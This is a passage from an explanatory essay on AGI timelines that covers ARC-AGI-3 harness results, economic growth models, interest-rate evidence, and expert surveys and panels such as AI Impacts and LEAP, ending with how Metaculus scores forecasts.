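These results are from games that ARC Prize keeps off its public site, run with its standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one leaves the model to decide what to write down for later. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but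 it also uses these settings in its own products.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further without changing any model's parameters. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report 95% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% with two Anthropic models. ARC Prize hasn't verified these results, and the procedure inflates them a little, because the team reran games with low scores and counted the better score. The results still suggest that software around a model can supply much of the world model it seemed to lack.

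ARC Prize now also reports scores from a second set-up, the Provider Adapter, which keeps a model's reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different set-ups. On the standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

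The gap between Astra's two scores can support either side of the dispute over memory. Someone who agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues can say that the adapter hides a weakness that the standard harness exposes. Someone who thinks existing parts are enough can reply that the adapter worked and cost less. These games don't show whether summaries would also be good enough for a job that takes months to learn.

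ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but does not claim it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and real work often has neither. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, where Astra still falls short. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after models could finish the games, but with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

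So the designers had identified a real weakness in the models of March 2026, but they could infer little from it about how long it would last. That counts against dates like Karpathy's decade more than against his diagnosis. LeCun could fairly answer that going from a model of a small, predictable game to a model of the physical world is a large step, and ARC-AGI-3 can't show how long that step will take.

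## Economic models and asset prices

The forecasts described so far consider how much it takes to build AI, what it can do and what it lacks. Economists can start from its effects instead. If AI could do most human work, output might grow much faster, so theories of growth can help assess whether and when that could happen. Investors who expected faster growth should value long-term assets differently, so asset prices may reflect when they expect it. Both approaches therefore mainly concern transformative AI.

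### Growth that speeds up

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The early doublings took millennia and the last one took 19 years, so growth at a constant rate describes this history badly. In Roodman's simplest model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, *Y*:

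growth rate = *a* × *Y*^*b*

If *b* is zero, growth is exponential. If *b* is positive, the solution is

*Y* = *C* / (*T* − *t*)^(1/*b*)

which becomes infinite in the year *T*. The best fit puts *T* at 2047, and the output figures that Roodman gives imply a *b* of about 0.56. Each time the years remaining until 2047 shrink tenfold, output rises about 61-fold. It reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

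Roodman added random shocks to the model to account for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. He had hoped that this would make infinite output merely possible, but the chance of never reaching it was 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. According to Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043.

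Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model breaks down beyond some point, and that growth could speed up sharply before then, most plausibly because of AI. But 2047 isn't really a forecast of AGI, because nothing in the data concerns AI. An earlier projection of this kind failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were apparently joking about the exact day, but the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

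Roodman's model also fits recent history poorly. He fitted it to the data up to successive dates and checked where the next figure fell in its predicted distribution. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution was a sharper break than the model predicted. All four figures since 1990 were low. The model's smooth curve implies growth of more than 6% a year in 2019, but the actual doubling over 19 years works out to only 3.7% a year.

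Growth theory offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness. A larger economy can support more inventors, and everyone can benefit from their discoveries because any number of people can use an idea at once. Roodman illustrates this with an economy in which one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. If people reinvest the larger output at the same rate, every input triples in the next round and output rises from 4 to 36.

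This loop works only if the number of workers grows with output, but in the past century or so richer people have had fewer children. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* was not surprised that a model of early growth stopped working once that happened. Davidson similarly argues that if new ideas become harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth steady, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. Under the same theory, growth would accelerate if extra output could again produce extra workers.

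### Machines as extra workers

AI could restore that link. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) assessed the chance of "explosive growth" before 2100, meaning that gross world product grows by more than 30% a year. Suppose a machine that does a worker's job costs twice the value of what it produces in a year, and its owners spend half of its output on more machines. If the machines don't wear out, their number grows by 25% a year. Human populations have never grown nearly that fast. If the machines also do research, better technology makes each of them more productive, and growth speeds up.

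Open Philanthropy commissioned this work because of its interest in AI timelines. Cotra's report had described transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by around 20–30% a year. If an economy can't grow that fast, no AI will meet this definition, however capable it becomes.

Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, models the loop in more detail. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which raise effective compute. AI trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the compute available for running it determines how much of that work it does. This work adds to output, part of which investors spend on more compute. The timing depends heavily on how much effective compute it takes to automate every task, which is as uncertain here as in Cotra's model.

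The main objection to such models is that tasks left to people will hold back everything else. Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, machines do a share *f* of them at almost no cost, and all the workers move to the remaining tasks. Output can then rise to at most

1 / (1 − *f*)

times its old level. Automating half of the tasks doubles output, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. To keep output growing by 30% a year, the share of tasks left to people would have to shrink by 23% every year. Real economies are more flexible, because people can buy more of whatever machines make cheaply, but the less willing they are to substitute, the closer growth comes to this limit.

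The limit disappears only if AI can do every essential task, so the definition of AGI matters. An AI that meets the LEAP definition could do all desk work while construction, nursing and much laboratory work still required people. Robots might soon be able to do those jobs too, or the jobs might become the bottleneck for decades.

Economists' estimates vary widely as a result. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because he thinks most of the tasks it can affect are of low value or hard to automate reliably. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, modelled three scenarios up to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage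 point to growth. In the most extreme, it does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, and the scenarios illustrate the model but don't establish how likely each outcome is. Even in the extreme case, fast growth need not be permanent. Under the formula above, automating half of all tasks once could roughly double output, which is about five years of growth at 15%.

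In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a change in economic statistics. He reasoned that if computers were increasingly able to replace labour, capital owners would receive a growing share of income, the capital stock would grow faster than output, and productivity growth would speed up. A few of his tests were positive, but most were not, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current AI boom. The tests also detect effects on the whole economy, so they would give little warning of a system that a company had built but hardly anyone had used yet.

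### Why AGI should raise interest rates

The price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next 30 years, whereas statistics on output describe the past. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a 2023 forum post that people who expect transformative AI have less reason to save, whether they think it will make everyone rich or kill everyone. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. Later that year, they developed the argument into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

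Suppose a person saves a dollar for *h* years at a real interest rate *r*, meaning the rate after inflation. The dollar grows by a factor of e^(*rh*). But the saver values later consumption less, by a factor of e^(−ρ*h*), where ρ is the rate of time preference. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, the saver will also be richer by then and will get less benefit from an extra dollar, by a factor of e^(−σ*gh*). The curvature σ measures how quickly that benefit falls as people get richer. Saving and spending are equally attractive when the three factors multiply to 1, which gives the Ramsey rule:

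*r* = ρ + σ*g*

With a time preference of 1%, a curvature of 1 and steady growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knew that AGI would arrive in ten years and raise growth to 20% for the following 20 years, average growth over the 30 years would be (10 × 2% + 20 × 20%) / 30 = 14%, and the 30-year real rate would be 15%.

Extinction risk raises ρ, because people value future consumption less if they might not live to enjoy it. A constant extinction risk of 12% a year would also raise the interest rate from 3% to 15%, even without extra growth. There is no direct evidence of how extinction risk affects interest rates, but studies of individuals support the mechanism. In Malawi, for example, people saved more when a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy.

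Uncertainty lowers the figure a great deal. A bond that pays a fixed amount is worth most in futures where people are still relatively poor, so those futures count for more in its price. In the example, the right to one dollar's worth of goods in 30 years is worth e^(−0.9), or 41 cents, if AGI doesn't arrive, but only e^(−4.5), or 1.1 cents, if it does. An investor who thinks the two equally likely will pay the average, about 21 cents, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5.2%:

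| Probability of the AGI boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

Interest rates are much more useful for ruling out near-certainty about AGI among investors than for telling whether they see a 5% or a 25% chance. If investors also feared a disaster that left survivors poor, they would save more as a precaution, which would lower rates further.

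### What the level of interest rates shows

Chow and colleagues put Cotra's 2022 timeline into a fuller version of the model. They assumed that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The 30-year real rate came out at 5.9%, against 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. The chance of extinction made little difference, as the theory predicts, but the timeline made a large one:

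| Timeline for transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 (close to Cotra's) | about 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13.0 points |

Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. They also showed that countries with higher real interest rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to grow faster over the following 10 to 20 years. They cautioned that these data cover only four countries and a few decades, and that many of the periods overlap.

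If the model is right, the conclusion about very short timelines is fairly strong, because nothing else in the data has pushed real rates near the levels the model predicts for such timelines. The evidence against moderate probabilities is weak. Even without transformative AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the actual rate. That error is larger than the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Real rates also move for other reasons. The US 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response. By 2025 it had risen further, to roughly 2.5%, still below the model's 2.8%.

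### Could the market be wrong?

Chow and colleagues argue that even if few investors have thought seriously about AGI, those who have could make a fortune. A three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would cut the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion, so anyone who foresaw it could profit by betting against them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written that he made such a bet. Market prices sometimes reveal information that outsiders can't easily get. In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian identified lithium as an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb from a jump in the share prices of lithium producers. But those investors were pricing something that already existed, so the example doesn't show that investors can foresee an unprecedented technology decades ahead.

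A bet against bonds is also hard to hold for that long. Rates might fall first and force the investor to close the bet at a loss. The investor would need the winnings least if AGI brought abundance, and would never collect them if it caused extinction without warning. Chow and colleagues answer that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could happen well before AGI. Someone who expects extinction could instead borrow cheaply and spend the money now, and would benefit even if the market never corrected itself. But most people can't borrow at close to the government's rate, so their borrowing would do little to move it.

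The argument also assumes that most savers would share in the gains. If only the owners of AI companies became rich, everyone else would still want to save. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy people have more influence on asset prices, so their reduced need to save would still raise interest rates. They add that an economy could hardly grow by 30% a year without benefiting people widely. But the people who gain most from AI may not be the ones whose savings set the price of safe bonds, so these replies don't settle the question.

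### How bonds react to new models

A different test is to measure how yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth.

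Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier or later around the release. The fall in yields was concentrated in the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. They found no statistically significant change in the other 13.

Many other events moved bond prices in those years, so they compared the results with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of the 17 releases, the probability of such a large change by chance was 0.7%, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. A stricter method gave 3%. With 30 days on either side, these probabilities rose to 4% and 12%, so the evidence for lasting changes is weaker. The pattern remained when they left out any one release. Yields still fell when they left out two or three, though not always by a statistically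 significant amount.

The direction of the change is hard to explain. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the lower yields as a fall in expected consumption growth. In the simple model in the 2026 version, the average release either lowers expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowers the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Taken literally, these estimates imply that over 30 releases investors cut their growth forecasts by about 1.5 points or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by almost three. Both are hard to believe of investors who were watching AI improve.

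Other explanations are consistent with investors expecting more growth. AI progress might shift wealth towards people who own shares, so that the typical buyer of safe bonds expects to have less. It might enrich people who save most of their income. Or it might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Howard Kung and James Paron, who also contributed to The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, developed this last explanation. There is some evidence against it, because yields on corporate bonds also fell and the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern.

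*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up study, found that bond yields fell around releases of models that companies keep on their own servers but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors may therefore be reacting to who will profit from AI as well as to how fast it is improving. Bond prices seem to respond to AI news, but nobody can convert that response into a date for AGI until economists know why it happens.

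### What economists expect from rapid progress

Interest rates can reveal a timeline only if investors think that AGI would greatly change the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated beliefs about AI progress from beliefs about its economic effects. They asked people how likely various rates of progress were and then how each would affect the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

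The respondents considered three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

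The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth, averaged over five years:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median comes close to the 30% that Davidson calls explosive. The economists' 3.5% is below the average for 1951 to 1973. But the economists were much less certain about this scenario, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2045–49.

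The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study lists the economists' reasons. They expected AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and computers had, and human labour to remain a bottleneck in some sectors. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Respondents who forecast the highest growth tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs that outweigh these obstacles.

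About 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. Weighting the answers to match the economists invited made little difference, but weighting can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure. The economists may also have found it hard to imagine the rapid scenario. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has, but that is a weak argument when machines could do most human work.

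Experts disagreed mostly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Only 5.2% of the variance was between scenarios, according to a thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). A low growth forecast therefore isn't good evidence that the forecaster expects AGI to come late.

The same is true of a low interest rate. If an investor who shared the economists' views became certain of the rapid scenario, their long-run growth forecast would rise from 2.5% to 3.5%. Under the Ramsey rule with a curvature of 1, the real interest rate they required would then rise by only one percentage point. The actual rate rose twice as much in 2022, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI.

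## Surveys and expert panels

Forecasters can survey people directly for dates and probabilities, whereas inferring investors' beliefs from asset prices requires the right economic model. Researchers who build AI are an obvious group to survey because they know which problems remain unsolved after years of work and which ones nobody has tried hard to solve. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and was profiled in TIME (Pillay, 2024), argues that without surveys the public hears mostly from the loudest researchers, whose views may differ from those of the rest.

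A large sample should also cancel out individual mistakes. If respondents' errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so averaging 2,778 answers makes it about 53 times smaller than one person's. Shared errors don't cancel, however. Suppose the individual part of each error is typically 40 years and the shared part is typically 15. The average of *n* answers is then off by about

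√(15² + 40²/*n*) years

which is 15.5 years with 100 respondents and 15.0 with 2,778. Beyond the first hundred or so, extra respondents hardly help.

### Early surveys

In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, and nearly all expected human-level machines to be at least 20 years away. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey in which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI to give the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Specialists in AGI tended to give earlier dates than the others.

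The same paper describes a poll that asked senior researchers honoured as Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would be achieved. No respondent chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Superintelligence is a higher bar than the one in Müller and Bostrom's survey, so the Fellows' seemingly far more sceptical answers are not directly comparable with that survey's results.

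Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and the same chance that it could do 99% of them within 50 years. A definition of AGI that requires "nearly all tasks" can therefore give a date decades later than one that requires "most". People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at the two general conferences. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to attend such a conference, so surveys of specialists in general intelligence will also tend to select people with short timelines.

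### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting authors from the main AI conferences and journals, whatever they work on. Its first survey, in 2016, went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Its latest, run in December 2024, went to people who had published at any of six venues in 2023. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the main figures.

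The core questions have hardly changed, so the waves form a series:

| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(For 2022, the table uses the HLMI date from Grace and colleagues. Portfolio gives 2059.)

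In 2016, the surveyed researchers' even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away. The date barely changed in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier in the next one, little more than a year later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between those two surveys. By the latest survey, at the end of 2024, the date had moved another five years earlier and was 18 years away.

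The dates for a 10% chance moved much less. In 2016 the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, or by 2025, and in 2023 they gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, but that is little evidence of whether the 10% forecast was good.

Comparing waves can also hide how individuals change their minds, because each wave has different respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey by another team, resurveyed some of the researchers from 2016. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. New respondents gave 2060 on a less demanding definition, which alone would have suggested little change since 2016. They also expected many narrower milestones, such as an AI-written bestseller, much sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

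### How the wording changes the answer

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour have nearly the same definition, so their forecast dates should be close together. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the gap of 56 to 104 years can't come from asking different kinds of people.

The order of the questions may explain why respondents asked about jobs gave later dates than those asked about tasks. The jobs group first estimated when machines could replace particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. If this caused the gap, the later dates may reflect more careful thought, or dwelling on the hardest job may have made people too pessimistic. Portfolio reports that AI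 Impacts still finds the size of the gap unclear and thinks differences in definition and wording explain part of it.

A second random split changes the form of the question. Half the respondents see fixed probabilities and supply years, such as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing. The other half see fixed periods, such as 10 and 20 years, and supply probabilities. Answers to both versions are points on the same probability curve, but Grace and colleagues found that fixed periods produced later dates.

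In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the answers to different questions can't all be true. He points out that respondents typically gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI arrives. But HLMI is already better than people at everything, and Mowshowitz thinks a system with such a different design would be better by more than a little. His argument depends on what counts as "vastly" better, so these answers don't strictly contradict each other. The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation is harder to explain.

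These effects make the dates less reliable than the changes in them. The same survey gave both 2042 and 2098, depending on the question. But both questions kept their wording between 2022 and 2024, and the date moved 18 years earlier for HLMI and 66 years earlier for full automation. Unless the sample changed in a way that favoured short timelines, researchers came to expect faster progress.

### One curve from many answers

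AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points and then averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps involve judgement calls.

The choice of curve matters most for people who think AGI is a long way off. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40. These answers don't determine when the chance reaches 50%. A gamma distribution puts that date more than a century away, but the respondent might think HLMI will arrive within 60 years or never. A gamma distribution can't represent a chance that HLMI never arrives, because its cumulative probability always approaches 100%. The published dates therefore depend on the assumption that HLMI will eventually arrive.

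The method of combining the curves can matter even more. Imagine two respondents, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 100, who each think that the chance is the same every year. The probability that AGI has arrived after *t* years is then

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the respondent's median. The average of the two probabilities reaches 50% after 26 years, when the first respondent's curve stands at 84% and the second's at 16%. Averaging the two medians would give 55 years. Neither method is a mistake. Averaging probabilities limits the influence of someone who answers "10,000 years", who can do no more than contribute a probability near zero. But a survey in which people disagree this much has no single answer that is independent of the method, and AI Impacts itself stresses how widely individual respondents disagree.

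### Who answers, and when

The response rate to the AI Impacts survey has fallen from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest wave. For that wave, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It discarded 472 of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate biases a survey's results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) worried that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not have opened the survey. The commenter was mainly discussing the questions on risk and acknowledged that Grace's team had taken steps to limit the problem. The same bias could affect timelines if unconcerned researchers also expect AGI later. Suppose the 10% who replied give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and the other 90% would have given it 35%. The true average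 is then 36.5%, and adding more respondents who think like the first group would not reveal the error.

Another bias probably works in the opposite direction. Leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts samples from, so their staff are likely to be under-represented. Those staff see unreleased models, and the heads of their companies expect much faster progress than the median outside expert does. Nobody knows which bias is larger. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's robustness.

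The delay in publication is a simpler problem. When the forum user Alex Chalk asked for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied in July 2025 that the new results should be out soon, but they took another 14 months. The respondents had answered before OpenAI released o3, whose time horizon METR put at under two hours. By the time their forecasts came out, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish tasks that take people a week. The 2042 date is therefore best read as what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

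A more recent poll produced different answers, although it can't replace the series. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. This definition is far easier to meet than one that requires "every task". A small poll by a news site may also attract people with strong views.

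The poll also asked what AGI would take, and 52.4% said a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% think AGI is here or will be within five years, at least 18% of the sample must hold both views. These respondents think something essential is missing, or was until recently, but don't expect a long wait for AGI.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to avoid several of these problems. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute surveys its panel every month, so readers don't have to wait years for an update. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in AI companies or on policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed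 their minds or because different people responded. It also asks participants to explain their forecasts in writing, which can show whether two people who both say 2050 expect the same obstacles.

Many of the questions concern the near future, so the forecasts can be checked against what happens. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

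The survey of April and May 2026 used the institute's demanding definition of AGI. The median year was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Both dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance.

Researchers at the end of 2024 put AI Impacts' HLMI in 2042, while LEAP's experts put AGI in 2050, after more than another year of rapid progress. This is puzzling because HLMI is the harder target in most respects and should therefore come later. It covers physical work as well and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP allows them to cost five times as much. LEAP does add two sources of delay, because the system has to be on sale and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies. But eight years is a long delay to attribute to those two requirements, and the detail in LEAP's definition may also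 have led experts to give later dates, as AI Impacts' questions about particular jobs did.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon from the same survey are also hard to reconcile with each other. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of 2026, and when it would reach eight hours:

| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Eight hours reached by |
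|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend but is slower than the pace since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. For it to reach eight hours only in 2030, it would have to take more than two years to double from 2027 onwards. The medians come from separate questions, so there may be no expert who gave both answers. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown. Others may have continued the trend for the question about 2026 and been generally cautious about the more distant one. If people treat distant questions this way, their AGI dates may be later than their own views of current progress imply.

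### Does building AI help people forecast it?

When a model fails a test, outsiders often can't tell whether the cause is a basic limitation or unfinished engineering. A researcher may know that the software around the model caused the failure, or that a method for fixing it already works at small scale. That knowledge is most useful when AI is changing quickly, because past trends are then a weaker guide to the next few years. There is some evidence that it helps, as Todd found that AI experts' recent short-range forecasts underestimated the pace of progress but were better than those of superforecasters.

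One reason to doubt AI researchers' forecasts is that the arrival of AGI depends as much on chip production, investors' patience, electricity supply and politics as on algorithms. Someone who has spent years improving image recognition may never have studied those other factors. Researchers also get little practice at long-range forecasting. An experiment shows within days whether an idea works, but nobody learns whether a 30-year forecast was any good in time to make a better one. And if researchers' knowledge determined their forecasts, people with similar knowledge should give similar dates. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74, though all had published at the same two conferences. Grace and her co-authors themselves say that experts' predictions "should not be seen as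 a reliable guide to objective truth", in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

Technical knowledge probably helps most in forecasting the next year or two and particular abilities, and least in forecasting a date decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally good. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what high scores will lead to.

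On LEAP's AGI question, the experts' and superforecasters' medians are only three years apart, so it makes little difference which kind of expertise one relies on. However, the two groups aren't independent, and both answered the same unusually demanding question.

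## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

AI Impacts invites people because they have published research on AI, whereas forecasting platforms reward people for having been right. The argument for rewarding accuracy is that it is a measurable skill, and some people have much more of it than others. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Keeping score also discourages exaggeration, because a forecaster who is often wrong loses points or money.

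A good forecaster can read what specialists have written and weigh it against politics, chip supply and other factors that affect when AGI will arrive. But skill at forecasting 300 days ahead may not extend to 30 years, and Todd found that superforecasters did worse than AI experts at predicting recent AI progress.

### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Anyone can open a Metaculus account. Forecasters give a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability curve for a date, and they can change either as often as they like. Metaculus combines each person's latest forecast into a "community prediction", giving more weight to recently updated ones.

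Its basic score for a yes-or-no question compares the forecaster with someone who always says 50%:

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely, and says so, scores 68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = 28. If the same person claimed to be 99% sure, the expected score would be −34. Forecasters can therefore expect a higher score if they report what they believe, provided the question resolves.

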